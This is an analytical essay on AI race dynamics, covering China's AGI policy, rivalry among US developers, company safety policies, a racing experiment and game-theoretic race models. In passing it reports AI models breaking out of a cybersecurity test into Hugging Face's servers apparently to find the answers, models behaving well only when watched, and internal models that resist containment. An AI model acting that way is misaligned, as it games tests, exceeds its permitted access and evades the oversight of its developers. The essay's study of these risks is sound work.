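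The Five-Year Plan promises monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. The only specific dangers it names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Officials have also drawn up nearly 200 AI standards and are organizing ethics reviews in several cities. These measures would help with many ordinary harms, but a review of how a company handles personal data would not reveal whether its model was deceiving its developers.

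Some Chinese experts want rules that deal directly with loss of control. Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, proposed four in a speech reported in Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026). An AI could make its own plans but not rewrite its final goals. It could improve itself but not approve its own upgrades, use resources but not keep acquiring more by itself, and use tools but not widen its own permissions. Fang's proposals are not law, but his rule on upgrades might forbid a "fully self-training" model, depending on what Z.ai means by that phrase.

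Fan also rejects building AGI first and adding safeguards later, because a model may behave well only when it can tell that someone is monitoring it. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for caution in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry". State media would be unlikely to publish such views if the government wanted to rush towards superintelligence regardless of the consequences.

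The government's requirements for companies are less impressive. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 without any sign of close official scrutiny, according to ChinaTalk. One of the article's contributors thought the government did not seem to check whether new models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anyone can download Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training (Chen and Gu, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, 2026). If it turned out to be dangerous, Moonshot could not recall the copies. But developers regularly talk to regulators in private, so the government may know more about these models than it appears to.

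Z.ai, a Chinese developer then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, along with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories promised to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The commitments were voluntary, and most Chinese developers did not sign them.

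Chinese writers, meanwhile, accuse the United States of being the careless one. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's servers, apparently looking for the test's answers. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), an article on *Qiushi*'s website, blamed an American approach that lets the market lead and pays little attention to safety. It proposed speeding up regulation while continuing to develop AI. This is the same fear that American developers have of China, and it rests on a real incident. A Chinese official who shared it would have as good a reason to want China to build AGI first as an American official has to want the United States to.

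Chinese officials also want AI that they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy, according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026). A government that values control so highly has a strong motive to avoid building a system it cannot control. This would reassure people who fear an accident, but not those who, like Amodei, fear authoritarian control of AI.

### How to recognize a state AGI project

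In February 2026, Chan suggested watching chip imports, control of computing power, and the openness of Chinese models. The table shows what each would look like under a state drive for AGI and under ordinary industrial policy, and adds official targets as a fourth sign.

| Sign | State AGI project | Ordinary industrial policy | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip imports | Buy as many of the best chips as possible | Limit imports to help Chinese chipmakers | Beijing limited imports of the H200 |
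| Computing power | Take over company data centers for one project | Leave it with many companies and regions | No known takeover |
| Best models | Keep them secret | Encourage companies to share them | Kimi K3 released openly in July; export controls proposed in October |
| Official targets | Set goals for what AI can do | Set goals for how widely people use it | Mostly goals for use |

China's limits on chip imports are strong evidence against a sprint. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two or three years would be very unlikely to reject the best chips it could buy. The limits are weaker evidence against a slower effort, because a government planning for a ten-year contest might refuse to depend on a supplier that its rival could cut off.

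The openness of Chinese models has changed the most since Chan wrote. ChinaTechNews' *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) reported that in July 2026, officials discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offense, and limiting who could invest in AI startups. On October 16, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

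The proposal was milder than the discussions. It exempted technology that developers had already released openly, and let foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. The ministry said it was partly trying to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. Leaders of Chinese laboratories had said in July that the government was not pressing them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Some developers have begun closing their models anyway, because they can charge for a model that people can't download. If more developers close their models, it would therefore be hard to tell why, unless the government ordered it.

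Together with the mention of AGI in the Five-Year Plan, these steps suggest that Beijing came to see advanced AI as more of a strategic asset during 2026. They are much weaker evidence that Beijing wants to reach AGI first, because a state that feared theft, hacking or dependence on foreigners would have taken the same steps.

All this evidence is public, and a secret project would be designed to leave no public evidence. Chan replies that if Beijing were hiding an interest in AGI, it would probably stop company founders from talking about it. This isn't very convincing, because a sudden silence would attract attention, and the founders' talk would be good cover. China also has a history of secret strategic projects. It kept its nuclear weapons and satellite program highly classified in its early years, and under Mao it built cities in remote regions to hide military industry from the United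 States and the Soviet Union.

Four contributors to the ChinaTalk article estimated how likely China was to keep its first Mythos-level model inside the government and turn its developer into a national champion. Three put the chance at 10%, 15% and 20%. The fourth, who thought China could easily hide such a system among all the companies now training models, put it at 45%. These are guesses about one model with dangerous hacking abilities, which a state could lock away without trying to build AGI. But they show how much informed observers can disagree from the same public evidence.

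A secret project would have the most trouble hiding its people. China has a limited number of top AI researchers, who know one another well, and many of them have worked or studied abroad. If several of the best stopped publishing and traveling at about the same time, their former colleagues would probably notice.

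## Do AI companies speed up because they fear each other?

If fear of a rival speeds up AI development, the effect should be visible in the decisions of the leading American developers, who compete most directly with one another. But it is hard to isolate, because companies have many other reasons to hurry. Customers pay for better models, researchers want to work with the best systems, and a company that plans to sell shares needs to show investors growth.

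Fear of losing customers to a rival can start a race, and so can fear of what the rival would do with AGI. Proof that the rival was careful would not reassure a company that was worried about its sales.

### OpenAI's founders and Google

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". In the email, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while the researchers earned startup-like pay. OpenAI was announced that December.

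Musk was most worried about DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. "If they win, it will be really bad news," he wrote, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, recalled his concern that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create "an AGI dictatorship". Musk has also said that Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take AI safety seriously enough. If Google had been more careful, that would have addressed his complaint about Page but not his fear of a dictatorship.

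OpenAI's founders meant to be careful themselves. In a November 2015 email that the company has published, Altman described planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

Fear of looking small next to Google also led the founders to announce ten times as much money as they had planned to raise. Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", Fortune (2024) reported. Musk eventually gave the nonprofit less than $45 million and other donors gave a little over $90 million, so the total was much closer to the original plan.

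These emails are better evidence than speeches or advertisements because the writers were not addressing the public. But Altman was asking Musk for help, so he had a reason to stress a danger Musk would care about. Many of the emails also became public through Musk's later legal fight with OpenAI, in which each side had a case to make.

Even so, Google probably changed the founders' decision. OpenAI had no product and no customers in 2015, so the commercial motives that could explain its later speed were still weak. The main alternative explanation is ambition, since Altman and Musk might have wanted to build AGI even if nobody else had been trying. In that case, Google affected when they started and how loudly they announced it.

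When OpenAI was new, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone there "to try to kill it". If he was right, OpenAI first affected DeepMind through ordinary competition, by driving up researchers' pay.

### How ChatGPT changed Google's pace

The clearest case of a company speeding up because of a rival came seven years later. Google had announced a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but had not released it widely, partly because wrong answers could damage its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. That December, the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March.

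Google already had the technology when it waited in 2022, so the technology cannot explain why it hurried in 2023. The obvious difference is that OpenAI had since released ChatGPT. Google was racing by the definition used here, because it moved faster and accepted more risk of error in response to a rival.

But ChatGPT threatened the search business that earned most of Google's money, and Google had little reason to see it as a step towards a dangerous AGI in careless hands. OpenAI would not have slowed Google down by promising to test its models thoroughly, though it might have by promising to stay out of search.

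Google also learned from ChatGPT that millions of people wanted a chatbot even if it made mistakes, so releasing one looked more profitable and less embarrassing than before. Google would have had this reason to release Bard even if OpenAI had closed the next day. So some of what looks like fear was a response to customer demand, though nobody can say exactly how much.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, after disagreements about how to build AI safely. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up the field. It released Claude in March 2023, when other companies' public models had nearly caught up and most of the benefit of holding it back was gone. Anthropic also needed revenue by then. The delay had hurt Anthropic commercially, because OpenAI had meanwhile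 won most of the consumer market.

Musk started another competitor, xAI, in 2023. He registered the company in March, the same month he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. When he introduced xAI in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. Altman had reasoned the same way in 2015. Musk had other motives too, including his quarrel with OpenAI, which he had left in 2018.

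Each of these founders may have been right to distrust the existing developers. But people who feared Google created OpenAI, OpenAI's chatbot made Google hurry, and people who distrusted OpenAI created two more developers. A new company founded for safety can be more careful than its rivals and still push them all to move faster.

### What safety policies say about careless rivals

Company safety policies are useful evidence because they describe, before any particular decision comes up, how a developer expects to treat its rivals. Anthropic's has changed the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause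 if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

Anthropic replaced this policy with a new version in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The text in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), cites a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

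The policy also says that the situation Anthropic fears "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore gave up an unconditional promise because of what it expected rivals to do.

Anthropic's new promises depend on what it knows about its competitors. Most apply only to "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose help with AI research has doubled the pace of progress.

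| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks its lead is significant |
| Strong evidence that all who have such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument for its safety | To match or exceed their reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
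| Strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The conditions follow the logic of the trust dilemma, because only a close rival that might be careless makes holding back expensive.

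However, the promises to delay apply only if Anthropic has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or careful. Without such evidence, the last row applies. A safe but secretive rival would therefore free Anthropic from its promise just as a reckless one would. The second condition is also hard to meet because all the competitors it covers must satisfy it. If Anthropic had five close competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of satisfying it, the chance that all five would is only about 33%.

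#### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, reverses the burden of proof. Its safeguards stay in place unless OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a dangerously capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI may then lower its requirements in that area, but only if:

- this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
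- OpenAI says publicly that it is making the change,
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

Suspicion of a rival would not be enough to meet these conditions. If every developer obeyed the last condition, a race to the bottom could not start, because the least careful developer could not point to anyone less careful to justify lowering its safeguards. The clause restrains OpenAI less when a rival follows no rules. The more dangerous that rival's system is, the less OpenAI's own safeguards affect the total risk, and the easier it becomes to argue that lowering them does little harm.

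Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The clause covers only changes to official requirements, but a company can also cut corners by spending fewer weeks on testing, which outsiders would be much less likely to notice. The Decoder noted that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

Google DeepMind set a looser condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

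Law can impose duties on a company that apply whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, says that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds enough protection. This rule does not make an exception if a competitor is careless, although OpenAI still judges what risk is acceptable.

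#### Fear or convenience

A company that wanted to drop an expensive promise for commercial reasons would also blame its competitors. Anthropic told Business Insider that it had changed its policy because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. "Competition" could mean a reckless rival or just one with a better product. Anthropic's planned share sale gives outsiders another reason to doubt the company's explanation.

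Anthropic made part of the change because it found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, not because of rivals. It now prefers to ask for a strong argument that a model is safe.

Anthropic's promise to use a long lead for safety, in the first row of the table, is some evidence of sincerity. A company that cared only about profit would want to exploit such a lead and would gain nothing by making this promise. But Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is long enough, and the leading companies have been so close together that the promise may never apply. The policies therefore show that fear of rivals affects what companies are willing to promise, but not whether it makes them build faster.

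### When OpenAI slowed down

Fear of rivals is not the only thing that sets the pace of leading AI companies, since OpenAI chose to slow down by itself in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and would pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

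Eleven days later, the company announced that it had also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and put its largest training run on hold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It had also made a new monitoring system compulsory for its most capable training runs. The system needs about 20% more computing power, so a ten-week run would take about twelve weeks on the same chips. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the changes to the evidence about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face.

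OpenAI had not applied this monitoring to the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. By that account, the safeguard was missing because OpenAI misjudged its own model, not because it feared a competitor. Having no rivals would not by itself have prevented the error, although a less hurried company might have checked more carefully.

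The slowdown was brief. By September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had classified the model as critical and described the safeguards for its release, and OpenAI released it that month. A company that accepts a delay of a few weeks may not accept one of a year. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since another break-in could have driven away customers and brought in regulators.

The pause does show the value of a promise made in advance. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during development for any model with critical abilities, so the company did not have to decide mid-race whether to have such a rule. But it announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework. The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI had disbanded in July the preparedness team behind the framework, while OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

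#### Models the public cannot see

By late 2026, some of the most important decisions were about models that companies had not released. Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In internal tests, these models had been hard to contain or control. Some employees thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

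If a company withholds a profitable model because it is dangerous, customers and rivals don't fully control the company's decisions. But the company can still race, because it can use the model for its own research. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Its staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would also make it harder for rivals to tell how far ahead a company was. A competitor that knew only that the unreleased models were much stronger than the public ones would have to guess the size of the gap, and a nervous one might overestimate it.

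The employees' fears are better evidence of the danger than of its cause. An employee may know that a model resists control without knowing whether the company's leaders kept training it because of Google, because of investors, or because they expected to solve the problem.

### An experiment with two players

Experiments can vary one thing at a time, whereas company records can't show what would have happened without a rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play a simple race for money, asking each to act for a company competing for "technological supremacy". Their main analysis covers 338 people.

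In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

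A player who won or tied after making Unsafe moves could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30% chance of a setback.

The following table gives a player's average earnings under these rules in a game of nine rounds, the expected length.

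| Player | Opponent | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the two higher levels of risk, a player who could choose only between always Safe and always Unsafe would be in a trust dilemma. But the game also let players move Unsafe just once, which was much more tempting because it won the whole prize if the opponent stayed Safe. Even in the 90% group, the chance of a setback was then 10% in a game of nine rounds and 18% in the shortest game, of five rounds. Many Unsafe moves may have come from a desire to win at little risk rather than from fear of the opponent.

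#### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han recorded their hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither of the two main ones. They expected players to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but about 56% of moves were Unsafe in both groups. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

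After seeing the first results, the researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, in which players chose Unsafe in 64% of moves. Players responded somewhat to risk, but they hardly distinguished between a large risk and a very large one. In the group with a maximum risk of 90%, a winner who played Unsafe as often as the average player had about a 50% chance of losing everything.

The finding most relevant to fear is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. It came from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not predict. In the two fullest versions of the main analysis, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 or 1.9 (coefficients of 0.61 and 0.64) for a player who had just played Safe and was in an average position. That would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about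 65%.

The analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance gives a weaker result. Its coefficient is 0.28, which multiplies the odds by only 1.3 and raises a 50% chance to 57%. The result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Because this analysis allows each pair its own general tendency to play Unsafe, it may hide some of the influence that partners had on each other in earlier rounds. The true factor could therefore be larger than 1.3, but how much larger is unclear from these data.

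The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one of the two fullest models, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third when both players had just played Safe (p = 0.048). In the other, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). Players who had just played Unsafe tended to play it slightly more when they were ahead. A simpler model that ignored these differences also weakly linked Unsafe play with being ahead.

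Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who tend to adopt whichever strategy earns most. With a maximum risk of 10%, players who always chose Unsafe came to dominate. At 60%, the most successful strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. A high personal risk can thus favor a cautious start even in a race. But the simulation matched the experiment best when earnings had little influence on which strategies spread, so it explains the real players' choices only loosely.

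#### What the experiment leaves out

In this game, only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and one player's setback did not hurt the other. An AGI catastrophe, by contrast, could harm everyone, including careful developers. Players could fear losing, as Google did after ChatGPT, but losing to a careless player was no worse than losing to a careful one. The game therefore left out the fear that a rival's AGI would be unsafe.

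Players could also see each other's past moves, earnings, risk and progress, which rules out most of the mistakes that could start an imagined race. A real developer may wrongly think its rival has cut its tests, and the rival may not be able to prove that it hasn't.

The experiment also did not change what players believed about their opponents. A direct test of fear would tell some players that their next opponent was likely to choose Unsafe, tell others that the opponent was likely to choose Safe, and give both groups similar opponents. Any difference in the first move would then come from the belief alone. In this experiment, an Unsafe reply could reflect fear, revenge, imitation or an attempt to catch up, since a player who had just lost half a step needed an Unsafe move to draw level. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore describe the pattern as an association, not as proof that one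 move caused the next.

The experiment also had no group that played alone for the same rewards, so it cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from rivalry and how much from the extra points that Unsafe moves earned. Its results, from strangers playing for a few pounds, do support the narrower conclusion that people who see a rival take a risk tend to take more risk themselves. This is one step in the spiral between A and B.

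### Strategy exercises

Strategy exercises offer more realistic choices than experiments but lack their control. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies over several years of imagined progress. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues drew on 43 of these games, held over four years, for a 2025 article in the journal *Futures*. They report that races between players tended to destabilize the imagined world, that company and national interests were hard to reconcile, and that players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust.

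These patterns resemble the worries of people who blame the race on mutual distrust, but they are weak evidence for that view. The games' designers decide how likely a hurried system is to cause a disaster and how easily one team can spy on another. If races in the game end badly, that may only reflect their assumptions. The observations come from the people who ran the games, and no comparison group played the same scenario with a friendlier or less capible rival. Players also know that the exercise is about the dangers of AI, and they can't lose a real company or war by making a bad choice.

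Such games are more useful for finding options that a formal model leaves out. A player in the experiment could only be Safe or Unsafe, but a team in Intelligence Rising can negotiate, steal a rival's work, strengthen its own security or ask a government to step in. If many teams independently find the same way to cheat on an agreement, people drafting a real agreement should expect somebody to try it.

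## Does knowing more about a rival make a race safer?

Players in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han always knew how far ahead or behind they were, while AI developers usually have to guess. Better information would sometimes make developers less afraid and more careful, but a developer might also learn that a rival is right behind it and cut its tests as a result.

### A race between skill and caution

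*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that later papers have built on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability x, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses its level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

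The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with caution. A team that drops every precaution gains 1 point. If µ is 10, that point will rarely change who wins, but if µ is 0.5, it can outweigh any difference in skill.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's victory than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means losing is 40% as bad as a disaster.

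Armstrong and colleagues calculate how safe the winner will be in equilibrium under different assumptions about what the teams know. In the table, n is the number of teams and Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the second-best team. If a formula gives more than 1, the winner is completely safe.

| What each team knows | Safety of the winner |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ/(en) |
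| Only its own capability | x/(en − e + 1) |
| Everybody's capability | Δ/e |

#### An example with two teams

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and µ is 2. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each has a 50% chance of winning. A completely safe team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. But it also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The two effects cancel out, so both teams stay completely safe.

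If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A team with a capability of 1.8 chooses 90% safety. A team with a capability of 0.4 will probably be beaten, so it has little to lose by taking risks and chooses only 20% safety. The more capable team still wins, so the winner's system is dangerous only if both teams are weak. The average risk of disaster is 33%.

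If both teams know both capabilities, the leader has to worry that the other team, the laggard, will overtake it. If the leader is 0.3 ahead, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety more than 0.3 below the leader's. At an enmity of 1, the laggard gets nothing from losing, so it will do this whenever it can. The leader can prevent it only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, because the laggard's safety can't go below 0. This creates a 70% chance of disaster. A leader that is at least 1 ahead can be completely safe, but with these numbers the lead is smaller in three races out of four. The average risk across all races is 42%.

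The formulas give these risks for two teams in other cases:

| Enmity | µ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When µ rises from 2 to 4, the risk falls much faster if teams know only their own capability, because a race is then dangerous only when both teams are weak. If both capabilities are public, a race is dangerous whenever the teams are close. The last row shows that openness can help if enmity is low. A laggard that doesn't much mind losing will concede to a leader that is just 0.5 ahead, but only if it knows it is behind.

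Teams in this model are always at least as safe when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, as when they know more. Armstrong and colleagues thought this ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now know much more and can't return to that state.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. If enmity is 0.5, µ is 2 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44%. If µ is 4, the same increase lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

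#### The laggard's fear of the leader

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity. If enmities differ and both capabilities are public, the laggard's enmity limits the leader's safety, because the laggard decides whether to gamble. If the leader is 0.4 ahead and the laggard's enmity is 1, the leader can choose a safety of at most 0.4 without prompting the laggard to gamble. If the laggard's enmity is 0.5, the limit rises to 0.8. So a leading developer that wants time for testing should care about how much its rivals dread its victory, as well as how much it dreads theirs.

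Developers could reduce that dread by agreeing in advance to a windfall clause, which requires whoever wins to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the winner must donate half, and each developer considers these donations 40% as bad as a disaster. According to Bova and colleagues' formula, this has the same effect on safety as cutting enmity from 1 to 0.625. In the example with two teams and public capabilities, the risk falls from 42% to 28%.

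Bova and colleagues also find that firms would rarely want to leave such an agreement after learning each other's capabilities. The promise still has to be believable, and they acknowledge that a firm with enough power might disrupt any legal attempt to enforce it.

### When luck helps to decide the winner

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety, as before. If it leads in performance by d, its chance of winning is

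1/(1 + exp(−md)).

Here m is decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20. If m is 0, both states have a 50% chance whatever they do, so neither has any reason to cut safety.

In this model, revealing capabilities reduces competition between states that are far apart, because both then know the laggard is unlikely to win. If the states are close, the same information leads them to cut safety sharply to get ahead.

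Decisiveness determines which effect is stronger. When luck matters a lot, two close rivals each gain little by cutting safety, so they stay fairly careful even if they know they are close. Weak states that can't see their rival's capability respond less to luck and keep taking risks. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public capabilities make the race safer than private ones if decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and more dangerous if it is above.

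If the better performer always wins, the earlier formulas apply. In this example, they give a risk of about 49% whether each state knows both capabilities or only its own, and 20% if neither knows either capability. Knowing the rival's capability as well as one's own therefore adds risk in this example when performance largely decides the winner but luck still plays a part.

It is hard to say how decisive the race to AGI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and developers know how to turn resources into progress, and low when success requires an unpredictable discovery. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and American and British officials were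 much more confident that spending money would produce a bomb sooner. For AGI, decisiveness could be high if more computing power reliably produces better AI, or low if AGI still requires a new idea.

A developer that thinks a few weeks' lead could decide the race will cut back on testing, so this belief can be dangerous even if it is wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress could make a race riskier for this reason.

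#### Harm from the loser's system

A developer can cause a disaster without winning, for example during a test. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also model races in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety. Both states are less careful in these races. A state that takes a shortcut still gets all the extra speed, but its own precautions do less to protect it because the other state's system might cause a disaster anyway.

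The risk can be much higher if the loser's safety also matters. In the same example, suppose the race is perfectly decisive and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability. If only the winner's safety matters, both states choose a safety of 0.8. If the loser's safety matters equally, they choose 0.44, and the risk rises from 20% to 56%. The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test, suggests that the second case is closer to reality for AI.

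### When a laggard gambles

Developers in these two models choose how careful to be but cannot decide to wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, lets two states wait until they understand a technology better. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, a weaker and safer version, or nothing. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

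A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows when it will take a risk. Suppose that it is sure to lose if it waits. Winning costs it nothing, losing costs e, and a disaster costs 1. If it deploys what it has now, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d. Otherwise it loses. Deploying is better when

e(w + d) > d.

If w is 30% and d is 20%, the laggard deploys when enmity is above 0.4. If w is only 5%, the threshold rises to 0.8. In the full model, the laggard also considers its chance of catching up, but it still deploys only if enmity is high and its inferior technology has a good enough chance of ending the race.

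A laggard therefore tends to wait if it is hopelessly far behind or can live with losing. The dangerous laggard is hostile and capable enough to have a chance of winning. If it catches up, it may become more careful. In one of Stafford and colleagues' illustrations, a state at level 1 that deploys the most powerful version it can build has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If it first reaches level 2, it can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1% risk.

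This seems to contradict the first two models, in which close races are the dangerous ones if they are decisive and both sides know they are close. The models differ in how progress affects safety. In Stafford and colleagues' draft, a state that learns more can make the same technology safer. In the other two, greater capability can make a state's system safer only by letting the state take more precautions without falling behind. Which assumption suits AGI better depends on whether developers who learn to build more powerful AI also learn to control it. OpenAI's admission that it had underestimated the model behind the Hugging Face break-in suggests they may not.

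#### When safety research backfires

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, neither state deploys the most powerful available version before mastering the technology if doing so carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Below about 17%, both always do. Research that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore lead two cautious states to deploy something dangerous.

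This complicates Rendall and colleagues' advice that rivals should share safety research even without an agreement. Sharing is more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states may already be deploying their riskiest systems. When enmity is low, a small improvement in safety could do more harm than a large one or none.

### Misjudging the gap

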